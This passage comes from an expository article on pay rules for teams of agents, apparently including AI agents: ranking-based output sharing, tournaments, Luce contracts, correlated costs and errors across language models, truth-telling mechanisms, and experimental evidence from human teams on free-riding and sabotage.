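The first rule is a Luce contract with equal weights. It does better than the second because an agent that succeeds alone gets 100 instead of 50. The third fails because each agent's reward depends on the other's success, and with these costs neither agent finds it worthwhile to start. If agent 1's task matters more, the principal can give that agent a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, which changes their chances of success to 46% and 33%.

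The budget may also consist of chances to win something indivisible, such as a follow-on contract. Two successful agents with equal weights would then each have an even chance. When both agents fail, which happens 36% of the time under the first rule, nobody receives anything. This does no harm if the principal has no other use for the money. If it could keep the money, it would again gain by reporting that good work had failed, unless the agents could check the result, as they usually can with a software test.

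### A prize won from other teams

Two companies may each field a team of agents to compete for the same contract. Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026), in *Dividing the Spoils*, analyse how each team's manager should divide the prize among its members. The teams compete on an odd number of components, with one member from each team working on each component, and the team that wins most of them gets the prize. Before work begins, each manager announces what each member will receive if the team wins. The member's share should be proportional to

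precision × closeness × pivotality

Precision is r for the judge of that component. Closeness is one team's chance of winning the component multiplied by the other's. Pivotality is the chance that the remaining components split evenly, so that this one decides the contest. Kuang and colleagues work through an example with three components, r = 1 for each, and equal prizes for the two teams:

| Component | Team A's chance | Closeness | Pivotality | Share of prize |
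|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.4 | 34.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.5 | 27.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.5 | 38.2% |

The third component earns the largest share because it is more likely to be decisive, although the first is the most evenly matched. Both managers choose the same percentages, even if one has a larger prize to divide or cheaper agents. Team A does not concentrate on the components it is likely to win. Each component is decisive in exactly the same situations for both teams, and each member's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two opponents' incentives, so the managers rank the components in the same order.

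This result shows how a manager can win, but winning may require more or less effort than is efficient. The result also assumes majority rule, shares that the managers fix beforehand, and a precision of at most 1 for judges who follow Tullock's formula. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that real procurement often uses weighted scores instead of majority rule.

Kuang and colleagues leave for future work the case where the winning team divides its prize according to its members' results. The running example suggests that ranking members within the winning team could greatly reduce the prize needed. Suppose there are two teams of two with a = 10, and a judge with r = 2 ranks the teams by total effort. At the efficient effort, the four agents produce 400. If the winning team splits the prize equally, the prize has to be 800 to bring about that effort, because each member free-rides on its teammate.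 If the same judge also ranks the winning team's two members and the first takes the whole prize, 267 is enough.

### Which rule to use

The principal can choose based on what it can observe and what it can divide. The gap and the thresholds for r in this table come from the two-agent example.

| Situation | Rule | What the principal must know |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can see and divide the revenue | Divide the output by rank, and give the winner all of it if r is below 1 | r |
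| The work produces nothing to divide | Commit a fixed pool, with a gap of 4a²/r between the prizes | r, the value of effort and its cost |
| Output involves no luck, r is at least 1, and the agents dislike risk | Split the output equally, but give it all to the agent ranked first if it falls short | The efficient output |
| Output involves no luck, no ranking is available, and the agents strongly dislike risk | Massacre contract | The efficient output and the agents' attitude to risk |
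| Output involves no luck, no ranking is available, and the agents are risk-neutral | Forfeit the output to an outsider who cannot influence the team | The efficient output |
| Each agent has its own task, which succeeds or fails, and the budget is fixed | Luce contract | Who succeeded, and the agents' costs if the weights are to be optimal |
| Teams compete on separate components | Divide the winning team's prize by precision, closeness and pivotality | r and each side's chances on every component |
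| Teams compete on their joint output | Rank the members of the winning team as well | r between and within teams, the value of effort and its cost |

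## Allowing for correlated costs and private information

In most of the examples so far, the agents had the same cost of effort and everyone knew it. On real tasks, an agent may fix one bug with a few thousand tokens and need a million for the next, and an agent that has dealt with the client may know better than its partners what a good answer is worth.

An agent's cost of effort has two parts. The *common cost* is the part that all agents share, such as the difficulty of the task or the price of computing when everyone buys from the same provider. The *individual cost* differs between agents, for example because one model needs more attempts than another.

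### Why costs move together

Copies of one model pay the same price per token and should find the same problems hard. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, had five models each solve 100 programming problems in four languages. After adjusting for the average effect of the language, they found that the problem itself explained 73% to 97% of the variation in a model's token use. These figures can also be read as the correlation in token use between two runs of the same model on the same problem. Token use is a fair measure of cost here because, with one exception, the models solved about as many problems in one language as in another.

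Copies of the same model still vary in how many tokens they use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. For the same model and fault, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. Differences between models were more systematic. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the order of the models by token use was the same on tasks that all of them solved and on tasks that none did.

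Even different models have some costs in common, because the task partly determines what work they must do. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), successful runs by different models used similar sets of tools on 58% of tasks.

A principal cannot easily estimate the common cost from the task. In Bai and colleagues' data, experts' estimates of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with token use, and 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were not much better, with correlations of at most 0.39. A pay rule that doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost is therefore useful.

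### One cost for everybody

Let effort e now cost each agent ke²/2, where k is the common cost. One more unit of effort costs ke, so efficient effort is a/k. Under the output-sharing contract, each agent stops where

ke = a/2 + ar(2s − 1)/2

The right-hand side is the same as before, and it equals a when the winner's share is (1 + r)/(2r). Each agent then puts in a/k, which is efficient for every k. The principal doesn't need to know k and can keep the same share when the next task is twice as hard.

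The agents do need to know k when they choose their effort. If they know only its average, each chooses an effort equal to a divided by that average, which is the best anyone could do with the same information. They therefore waste some effort because they forecast k poorly, but the pay rule doesn't add to the waste.

A fixed-prize tournament lacks this property. Suppose a = 1 and r = 2, and the principal sets the prize gap at 2, which is right for k = 1. Each agent then exerts effort 1/√k, which responds too weakly to the cost.

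| Common cost k | Efficient effort | Effort, output sharing | Effort, fixed prizes | Surplus lost, fixed prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 17% |

The agents keep competing for a prize that is too large for the work when the task is hard, and they stop too soon when it is easy. A principal could adjust the prizes to each task, but experts' estimates of difficulty seem too unreliable for that.

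The output-sharing result depends on output being proportional to total effort or to a power of it. If output approaches a ceiling, the right share changes with k, though not by much. Suppose r = 1 and efficient effort brings output to 63% of the ceiling. The winner's share should then be 79%. If the cost doubles, efficient effort brings output to only 50% of the ceiling, and the winner's share should be 85%.

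### Costs that differ

Individual costs are harder to deal with. Suppose a = 1, r = 2 and s = 0.75 as before, but k is 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. Their efficient efforts are 1 and 0.5, output is 1.5, and agent 1 wins 80% of the time. Each agent's last unit of effort then costs it exactly 1, so the contract has to return 1 for it. The actual return is the agent's expected share plus what the extra effort adds to its chance of winning the gap:

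Agent 1: 0.65 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.89

Agent 2: 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83

Both returns are below 1 because effort affects the outcome less in a lopsided contest, where agent 1 will probably win anyway and agent 2 will probably lose. Both agents therefore do too little, with equilibrium efforts of about 0.87 and 0.39.

A wider gap between the winner's and loser's shares helps, but no single gap makes both agents' efforts efficient. At the efficient efforts of 1 and 0.5, agent 1 would need a winner's share of 82% and agent 2 would need 88%. Gershkov and colleagues restore efficiency by letting the share depend on who wins, but this requires the principal to know both agents' costs.

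The exception is again winner-takes-all pay at r = 1, where each agent expects to receive its own contribution, ae. An agent with cost k therefore chooses a/k whatever its partners' costs are, so neither the principal nor the partners need to know k. The table shows the surplus lost in a team of two when the principal uses the share that would be right for equal costs.

| Higher cost ÷ lower cost | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
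|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 3 | 0% | 9.4% | 18% |

Equal shares without a ranking would lose 25% in every row, so the ranking is still worth using. But a more precise judge makes the problem worse, because the weaker agent is then less likely to win and the stronger one less likely to lose. A principal with a very uneven team might do better with a judge whose r is close to 1, as long as the agents can tolerate the risk of winner-takes-all pay.

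The losses in this table depend only on the ratio of the agents' costs, because a common cost only changes the scale of everyone's effort. Correlation between the agents' costs therefore reduces the loss. Suppose each agent's cost is typically double or half its average. If the two costs are unrelated, one agent's will typically be about 2.7 times the other's, and at r = 2 the team loses 7.5% of the surplus. If they correlate at 0.73, the lowest figure for any model in the programming study, the typical ratio is 1.7 and the loss is under 1%. A team of copies of one model can therefore use a single winner's share with little loss, but a team that mixes a low-cost model with a high-cost one may not be able to.

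### When one agent knows what the work is worth

Agents may also differ in what they know about the value of effort, a. Gershkov and colleagues' *How to share it out* gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient before treating them with a team of nurses. Only the doctor knows how much the team's care can achieve, and could blame a bad result on the patient's condition. A lead agent that has read the client's full instructions is in a similar position if its subagents have seen only a summary.

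This agent, the *leader*, may be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose a = 10, r = 2, the winner gets 75%, and only the leader knows a. If the leader claims that a is 20 and its partner believes it, the partner puts in an effort of 20. The leader's best response is an effort of about 6.5. It will probably come second, but it nets 57.8 instead of the 50 it would get by telling the truth. The partner makes a net loss of 14. A partner that foresees this will ignore the leader's claims, and the team loses the benefit of what the leader knows.

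The mechanism that Gershkov and colleagues propose has four stages.

1. The leader learns a. All the agents see the sharing rule and decide whether to accept it, and the team forms only if everyone does.
2. The leader publicly reports a value, â, which may be false.
3. All the agents choose their efforts at the same time.
4. The output y and the ranking become known, and the agents divide y by a rule that depends on the ranking, on y and on â.

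For two agents with costs of e²/2, the rule gives the winner

y(1/2 − 1/(2r)) + 2â²/r

and the loser the rest of y. If the report is true and both agents put in efficient effort, y is 2a² and the winner's share is the usual (1 + r)/(2r). If the output falls short of what the report implied, the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay widens. At r = 2 the winner gets y/4 + â² and the loser 3y/4 − â².

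The rule removes the temptation in two steps. First, whatever the leader has reported, it does best by putting in the effort that would be efficient if the report were true. A leader that claims 20 when a is 10 therefore does best by putting in 20 itself. If it put in only 6.5, as before, while its partner worked, it would probably come second and have to pay in about 200.

Second, both agents then make the same effort, so each wins half the time. The leader's expected payoff is half the output minus its own cost, or aâ − â²/2, which is half of the team's surplus. The surplus is largest when â = a, so the leader does best by reporting the true a.

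| Leader's claim (true a = 10) | Partner's effort | Leader's net, 75/25 split | Leader's net, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48.0 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 57.8 | 0 |

Under the new rule, the loser could receive a negative payment, which limited liability forbids. In this example, the negative payment isn't needed. If the loser's pay can't fall below zero and the winner takes the whole output instead, a leader that claims 20 can still net at most about 14.

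The rule requires more knowledge than the ordinary winner's share does, because the principal has to know the cost of effort to work out what output a truthful report implies. Gershkov and colleagues prove that the equilibrium exists under fairly narrow conditions: output is proportional to effort, the ranking precision r equals the power in the cost function (both are 2 here), and the highest possible value of a is at most n times the lowest. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the paper gives an example where they don't all hold and the equilibrium still exists.

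The idea extends to several other kinds of team. An earlier draft by Gershkov and colleagues covers a leader that has only a noisy signal of a. The idea also works when several agents each hold part of the information, if they are otherwise alike, because each still expects an equal share of the surplus. The team can also use the reports to choose between rival projects. If the principal can rank only some of the agents, the informed agent must be one it cannot rank, because a ranked agent would exaggerate. A lead agent that hands out the work and assembles the results fits this role.

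The mechanism fails when each agent privately knows the value of its own effort and these values differ. One then cannot tell from total output how much each agent's last unit of effort added, and Gershkov and colleagues show that no rule of their kind can produce both honest reports and efficient effort. In their example, however, the judge ranks effort. If the judge instead ranks the agents' contributions, with r = 1, and the winner takes everything, each agent's expected pay is again its own contribution. Every agent then works efficiently without reporting anything.

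A team can also do without reports if the other agents can observe the leader's effort. The leader chooses its effort first, and the others infer a from it. If output is proportional to effort and the winner's share is the ordinary one, their best response is to match the leader's effort. The leader then expects an equal part of the output less its own cost, so it picks the efficient effort. An operator could arrange this by letting subagents see the lead agent's activity log, though the log has to show real effort and not just a large number of tokens.

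### Checking reports against each other

If several agents know about the same thing, the principal can compare their reports. Fleckinger and colleagues mention papers from 1985 and 1988 in which Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea. When agents' private information is correlated, each agent's information helps it predict what the others will report, so the principal can offer bets that are fair to an agent that reports honestly and bad for one that lies.

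Suppose each of two agents knows whether its own cost is high or low. High and low costs are equally likely, and the two agents' costs match 80% of the time. An agent with a low cost could gain 10 by claiming a high one. The principal adds a side bet for any agent that reports a high cost. That agent receives 3.33 if the other agent also reports a high cost, and pays 13.33 if the other reports a low one. An honest high-cost agent expects 0.8 × 3.33 − 0.2 × 13.33 = 0 from the bet, so its average payoff doesn't change. A low-cost agent that lies expects 0.2 × 3.33 − 0.8 × 13.33 = −10, which cancels its gain.

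In theory this works with any amount of correlation, however small, but the stakes grow quickly as the correlation weakens.

| Costs match | Agent receives if reports agree | Agent pays if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 51% | 245 | 255 |

Agents with limited liability cannot make these payments, and agents that dislike risk would not accept them. The principal also has to know the match rate accurately. If it sets the bet for 80% and the true rate is 70%, an honest high-cost agent loses 1.67 on average and may prefer not to take part. Fleckinger and colleagues call it "provocative and controversial" to conclude that a principal can use such details to extract all the benefit of private information. In their own model of hidden effort, correlation reduces what the principal has to pay, but the effect is less extreme.

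The check makes honesty an equilibrium, but two agents that both always claim a high cost also pass it, and each collects the 3.33. Copies of one model might arrive at the same lie without communicating.

Models may also agree because they are making the same mistake, as AI judges can. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to a set of hard science questions. That test was small, and one comparison used only 12 questions that both models got wrong. A side bet can at best get an agent to report what it believes. If every copy of a model believes that a hard task is easy, their honest reports will agree and will all be wrong.

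### When results move together

Agents' results can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to their costs. For example, two agents may search the same database on a day when half its records are missing, and both may write poor reports however hard they work. Unlike a common cost, which affects how much effort the agents choose, this shared luck affects what a given effort produces.

Fleckinger and colleagues show how such luck affects the choice between relative pay, which rewards an agent for doing better than its partner, and joint pay, which rewards both for doing well together. In their model, each agent's task either succeeds or fails, and the principal can see which. The principal funds the bonuses itself and keeps whatever it doesn't pay out. Suppose effort costs an agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%. The table shows how much the principal must pay each agent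 on average to make effort worthwhile, depending on which outcomes earn the bonus.

| Correlation of successes | Agent succeeds | Agent succeeds and partner fails | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.42 | 3.00 | 1.75 | 3.83 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| −0.42 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 2.17 |

When the agents' luck is positively correlated, an agent that succeeds while its partner fails has probably worked, because luck alone would usually have given both the same result. A bonus for that outcome therefore rarely goes to an agent that did nothing. When the correlation is negative, joint success is the better sign of effort. Joint pay also becomes cheaper if one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success, even when their luck is unrelated.

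Joint pay can leave both agents shirking, which these averages don't show. Effort by both is an equilibrium, but if an agent expects its partner to shirk, its own effort raises the chance of a joint success by only 8 percentage points. With the bonus of 8.33 used here, that adds 0.67 to its expected pay, less than the effort costs. Under relative pay, a shirking partner makes effort more attractive.

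Evidence on AI systems suggests positive correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. This measure doesn't include how often two models fail on the same question. Kohli's nine judging models provide more direct evidence, as their errors correlated at 0.39, close to the first row of the table.

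Choosing dissimilar models reduces the correlation but doesn't seem to make it negative. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how often pairs of models made the same error, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also used a compression program to detect patterns that the models' writing had in common. Pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 on the error scale, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of what the models wrote made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). A principal that wants independent agents therefore learns little from seeing them express different ideas.

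These results come from questions with fixed answers and may not hold for open-ended work. If they do, they favour comparing agents that work on the same task over rewarding them jointly.

However, the savings in the table don't apply to a team that divides its own output, because they come from the principal keeping the bonus when both agents succeed or both fail. In this example, a tournament that always pays out needs a prize of 10, or 5 per agent, whatever the correlation. Higher correlation removes luck from the comparison but also produces more ties, and with only two possible results these effects cancel out.

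Correlation does help when results come in finer grades. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2014) assumes that each agent's result is its effort plus normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ. If the luck of two agents has correlation ρ, the difference between their results has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The gap needed between fixed prizes is proportional to this standard deviation, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the gap compared with independent luck. In a team that shares output, the same correlation makes the ranking more precise, so the winner's and loser's shares can be closer together.

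Comparing agents has a further advantage when they dislike risk. Nalebuff and Stiglitz were among the economists who showed in the 1980s that a tournament protects agents from shared luck, so the principal has to compensate them less for uncertainty. But tournaments also create risk. Fleckinger and colleagues note that large tournaments make rewards rare and all-or-nothing, and so do not always beat paying each agent for its own results.

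Kvaløy and Olsen mainly study bonuses that no court can enforce, which the principal pays only because it values the agents' future work. This limits the size of the bonus, so the amount of effort each dollar brings matters. If the principal can see only the team's total, it should pay everyone a bonus when the total passes a threshold. Negative correlation between the agents' luck strengthens this scheme, because good and bad luck offset each other and the total becomes a better measure of effort. For two agents, a correlation of −0.5 halves the variance of the total compared with independent luck, so the same effort requires a bonus about 29% smaller. A correlation of +0.5 requires a bonus about 22% larger than independent luck does.

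Negative correlation can reverse the usual disadvantage of large teams. If every pair has a correlation of −0.1, the total for ten agents varies less than the total for two. Such teams are hard to assemble, since no three agents can all have pairwise correlations below −0.5. Kvaløy and Olsen suggest that teams of people with different expertise come closest, because the members face different demands and one can step in when another fails.

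Kvaløy and Olsen find that if the principal can see individual results, the best scheme is a tournament in which the agent with the better result gets the bonus only if it also did better than its partner's result would predict. For example, if the partner's result is 10% below normal and the correlation is +0.5, the winner can be up to 5% below normal and still get the bonus, because both agents probably had bad luck. At a correlation of −0.5, the winner must be at least 5% above normal. Negative correlation still favours joint pay more than it favours this tournament. The published version, *Relational Contracts, Multiple Agents, and Correlated Outputs*, also finds that correlation affects both the efficiency and the design of the best tournament.

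The case for joint pay assumes that the principal can add its own money. If the agents can only divide what they produce, joint pay means fixed shares, which bring back free-riding even when the agents' luck is negatively correlated. Such a team still needs the ranking, with a larger pay gap between ranks to make up for the noisier comparison.

A principal can estimate the correlation by running its agents on past tasks of similar difficulty, with the same token budget each time, and checking whether they tend to do well on the same tasks. If they do, it should compare the agents. If one agent tends to do well where the other does badly, and the principal can fund a bonus, it should consider paying them for the joint result.

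## What ranking-based pay has done in human teams

The contracts described so far are designed for agents that care only about money and how hard they work. Economists have mostly tested such contracts on people, who also care about their friends and their standing.

### Ranking whole teams on a fruit farm

*Team Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2012) reports an experiment that changed how a British fruit grower rewarded its pickers during the 2005 harvest. The pickers worked in teams of five. The farm paid each team by the kilogram and split the money equally among its members, so a picker received only a fifth of the pay for each extra kilogram they picked. Each picker had a separate row of plants, so a team's output was the sum of its members' output, as in the running example. The pickers could form new teams every week if all five members agreed.

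The farm kept this piece rate all season and added to it twice. On 4 August it began posting a daily chart of every team's productivity. On 2 September it added a weekly cash prize for the most productive team on each site and for each type of fruit. Both changes compared whole teams. The farm never measured what each person picked, so nobody could outrank a teammate.

Posting the rankings cut average productivity by 14%. Adding the prize then raised it by 24% from that lower level. Together, the rankings and prize raised productivity by about 6% compared with the piece rate alone, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the farm had no detectable gain to offset the cost of the prize.

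Strong and weak teams reacted very differently. The table covers 407 teams, arranged by productivity after adjusting for working conditions.

| Position among teams | Posting rankings | Adding the prize | Both, compared with piece rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −34% | No detectable effect | −33% |
| 25th percentile | −13% | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Median | No detectable effect | +31% | +30% |
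| 75th percentile | No detectable effect | +38% | +32% |
| 90th percentile | No detectable effect | +46% | +42% |

The losses seem to have come mainly from changes in who worked with whom. Under the piece rate alone, 21% of the pairs within a team were friends. This fell to 13% with the rankings and 12% with the prize, as pickers increasingly teamed up with others of similar ability. Bandiera and colleagues had already found that pickers on this farm consider how their effort affects their friends' pay, so teams of friends free-ride less. In teams that stayed together, the rankings had no detectable effect on productivity and the prize raised it by 25%. However, only 14 teams lasted through all three stages, and they may have been unusual. A principal that assigns the teams itself would avoid this re-sorting.

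The farm introduced each change for everyone at once, because pickers would have noticed colleagues on a different scheme. The estimates therefore depend on separating the effects of each change from those of the season. Before adjustments for the field, the pickers' experience and the date, the rankings appeared to cut productivity by 31% and the prize to raise it by 36%. Productivity did not change similarly on those dates in the previous year's harvest, which supports the direction of the effects more than their exact size.

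### Competing groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost of effort and can therefore calculate how much effort someone who cared only about money would choose. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several pay rules on 408 students, most of them in groups of six. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that rose with its square, and every unit of effort earned the group 1.5 points on average. The efficient effort was 75, while a selfish student under equal sharing would choose 12.5. Under equal sharing, average effort began at 34.9 and fell to 18.6 by the 25th and last round, so the students free-rode more slowly and less completely than the theory predicts.

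In another version, two groups competed. Each group's members still split its revenue equally, but the group with the lower output paid the other 360 points. In theory, this raises effort sixfold, from 12.5 to 75. Bandiera and colleagues report an actual increase of 66%. Group output averaged less than 300 over the last five rounds, compared with the 450 that efficient effort would have produced.

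Competing groups still produced more on average than groups given a target, and their output varied less from group to group. The target rule, based on Holmström's, let members share the revenue only if output reached 450, and otherwise gave them about one point each. Efficient effort is an equilibrium under this rule too. But output also depended on luck, so even a group working efficiently would have missed the target about half the time, and groups that missed it often enough gave up.

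A group's past also affected its effort. Groups that ended equal sharing with an average effort below 10 began the next pay rule about 19 points lower than groups that ended it between 30 and 40. Nalbantian and Schotter attribute this to a lack of trust. If they are right, ranking will do less for a team whose members already free-ride than for a new one.

When individuals compete instead of groups, their average effort can come much closer to the theory's prediction. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt found this in *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987), but effort varied widely between identical tournaments. In later experiments, too, effort varied more in tournaments than under equivalent piece rates. This variation reduces the team's surplus even when average effort is efficient, because each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. In the running example with a = 10, the team loses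 9% of its surplus if efforts average the efficient 10 but have a standard deviation of 3.

Agranov and Tergiman (2013) point out in *Incentives and Compensation Schemes* that earlier experimenters, including Bull and colleagues, chose the payments so that the theory predicted the same effort under every scheme. The earlier results therefore show how reliably each scheme produces a given effort, but not which scheme a principal should choose.

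### Ranking the members of one team

The output-sharing contract ranks people who also depend on one another's work. *Relative Rewards within Team-Based Compensation* (Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 2008) tested a similar combination by giving a team's highest contributor a bonus on top of the shared pay. Without the bonus, people cooperated voluntarily. Only a substantial bonus raised effort and efficiency, and it seemed to crowd out some of the voluntary cooperation.

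Dutcher, Oexl, Ryvkin and Salmon examined this trade-off more closely in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, with 264 people in 66 teams of four. Members shared the team's output equally, each receiving a quarter of a token for every unit produced. In two thirds of the rounds, one member also won a bonus of 100 or 500 tokens, and each member's chance of winning equalled their share of the team's output. Members could spend effort on their own work, on helping each teammate or on sabotaging them. The table shows the results for teams whose members all had the same ability. The theoretical prediction is before each slash and the observed average is after it, and negative values for help mean sabotage.

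| Ability | Bonus | Own effort | Help per teammate | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 9.8 / 23.6 | 9.8 / 8.3 | 156 / 197 |
| Low | 100 | 28.5 / 33.3 | 3.5 / 0.7 | 156 / 144 |
| Low | 500 | 103.5 / 57.8 | −21.5 / −5.5 | 156 / 187 |
| High | 0 | 19.5 / 35.5 | 19.5 / 14.4 | 625 / 605 |
| High | 100 | 28.9 / 39.1 | 16.4 / 7.1 | 625 / 483 |
| High | 500 | 66.4 / 63.4 | 3.9 / 2.4 | 625 / 578 |

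In the high-ability teams, the small bonus raised effort by only 10% and halved the help teammates gave each other, so output fell by 20%. The large bonus raised effort much more, but output was no higher than with no bonus.

These results are weaker evidence against ranking than they seem, because Dutcher and colleagues chose the costs so that, in theory, the extra effort and the lost help would cancel exactly. The theory therefore predicted that the bonus would leave output unchanged, but the small bonus lowered it. The bonus was also extra money from outside the team, so the experiment does not test a balanced division of output.

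When there was no bonus, the members also free-rode much less than the theory assumes, so a ranking had less free-riding to reduce. Efficient effort was about 39 for people of low ability and 78 for those of high ability. Under equal shares, selfish members would have put in a quarter of that, but the teams in the table put in 60% and 45%.

The mix of abilities in a team also affected output. Suppose a manager has four people of each ability and must divide them into two teams. In theory, total output is 781 however the manager divides them. Judging by the experiment's averages, putting two people of each ability in each team would produce 937 with no bonus, 727 with the small bonus and 829 with the large one. Putting three people of one ability and one of the other in each team would produce 751, 610 and 615. The even mix also had higher averages than two teams that each had only one ability,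 but that difference was at most marginally significant.

*A Theoretical and Experimental Study of Output-Dependent Prize Tournaments* (Güth, Levínský and colleagues, 2015) tests a scheme closer to dividing output by rank. The prize rose with the agents' output. This scheme outperformed both fixed prizes and piece rates, in theory and in the laboratory, which supports sharing output over setting a prize in advance.

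### Withheld help and sabotage

Relative pay can reward an agent for making its rivals perform worse, a danger the economist Edward Lazear analysed in 1989. In a workplace, this can mean withholding information, denying a colleague resources or damaging their work. Dutcher and colleagues reviewed field and laboratory studies and concluded that the evidence mostly confirms the theory. These studies include *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), in which participants did real work, and Harbring and Irlenbusch's *How Many Winners Are Good to Have?* (2008) and *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011).

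In some models of ranking-based pay, able workers attract more sabotage because they are the main threat. In another, the favourite is more likely to sabotage and the underdog is more likely to help. Dutcher and colleagues report that later experiments supported these basic predictions. In their own experiment, the single able member of a team was predicted to sabotage each weaker teammate by 31 units when the bonus was 500, but the average was 11.

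Withheld help is harder to observe, but the available evidence suggests that ranking-based pay reduces helping too. Drago and Garvey (1998) suggest that people help less when promotion incentives are strong, and Brown and Heywood (2009) report similar results from a survey of finance employees. Hamilton and colleagues (2003) found indirect evidence that able workers were willing to help weaker ones at a garment factory that had switched from individual to team pay. Surveys and studies of a pay change at one company cannot isolate the effect of pay as cleanly as an experiment can.

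*Helping in Teams* (Danilov, Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2014) studied two possible remedies: a bonus for the whole team and a statement of corporate values. Its model predicts that people help less as relative rewards grow. According to Dutcher and colleagues, behaviour in the experiment matched the predictions well. Participants made a single paid decision after extensive training, whereas those in the experiment with bonuses of 100 and 500 stayed with the same teammates for 24 rounds. Part of the gap between theory and behaviour in the 24-round experiment may therefore come from inexperience or from relationships within the team.

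Sabotage also requires an opportunity. Bandiera and colleagues note that the fruit pickers had little chance to interfere with other teams, because each team had its own rows.

### Prizes within and between teams

*Adding Tournament to Tournament* (Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian, 2019) combined competition between teams with competition within them. The experiment put 144 students into teams of three, and each team competed against one other team for ten rounds. Teammates could chat before each student privately chose how many of 60 points to spend on effort. There were two prizes of 180 points, one for a team to share equally and one for individuals. Depending on the rule, teams competed against each other for the prizes, teammates competed against each other for the individual prize, or both.

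The theory predicts different efforts for students who maximise their own earnings and for teams that act as one player.

| Competition | Predicted, selfish members | Predicted, team acts as one | Observed average | Standard deviation between pairs of teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Within teams | 20 | 0 | 25.1 | 7.8 |
| Between teams | 10 | 30 | 42.6 | 11.3 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 47.2 | 4.2 |

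Competition between teams raised average effort far above the level expected of selfish players, and above that expected of players completely loyal to their team. But it did not stop free-riding. Students put in nothing in 103 of 720 decisions when only the teams competed, and in 31 of 720 when teammates also competed with each other. Effort also declined over the rounds when only the teams competed, but stayed fairly stable when teammates competed too.

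Whether the combination raises average effort is less certain. The difference of 4.5 points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Among students who experienced both rules, the difference was 13.5 points and statistically significant, but this comparison has only eight independent observations.

Ranking within a team can fail when members agree to hold back effort. When only teammates competed, 60% of the chat conversations included proposals or agreements to hold back, and in 14% someone suggested taking turns to win. With both kinds of competition, the share about holding back fell to 15%. Agreeing to hold back makes sense when the prize is fixed, because members save effort and still receive the same total. A team that divides its own output gains nothing from such an agreement, because its joint surplus is highest at efficient effort.

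Effort in this experiment decided who won the prizes but produced nothing, so as people tried harder, average earnings fell from 110.5 points per round without competition to 72.4 with both kinds of competition. The results show that combined prizes motivate people, but they are only worth using if the work is worth more than the effort it takes.

### Which results depend on human traits

Someone who cared only about money would also free-ride under equal shares, work harder for a prize within reach, and help less when a teammate might win the bonus instead. Incentives can therefore explain the direction of most of these results without appealing to other human traits. Tiredness cannot explain the main laboratory results, because effort there was a number that participants chose and paid for. It may have mattered on the farm, where people picked fruit for months.

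The rankings the farm posted did not affect pay, but the pickers still changed teams, which Bandiera and colleagues attribute to concern for status. Productivity then fell because of lost friendships. An agent with no friends and no concern for status would have had no reason to react to the rankings.

Some apparent effects of competition may be reactions to inequality. Dutcher and colleagues cite an experiment by Buser and Dreber (2016) in which people cooperated less after competing with one another, but the results were similar when chance alone decided who received the prize.

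Guilt may also make people work for a team. Hua Chen developed a model in which people dislike being responsible for their team's defeat, so they can work harder in a contest between teams than in one between individuals. In a four-person laboratory contest, strangers made the same average effort whether they competed in teams or as individuals. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman and colleagues, 2022) recommends basing part of less able workers' pay on equal sharing if they are strongly averse to guilt.

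Without these traits, ranking would raise effort by a larger percentage but also lead to more sabotage. In the low-ability teams, the bonus of 100 raised people's effort by 41%, while purely selfish members would have tripled theirs, from a much lower starting point. But with the bonus of 500, selfish members would have sabotaged one another about four times as much as people did.

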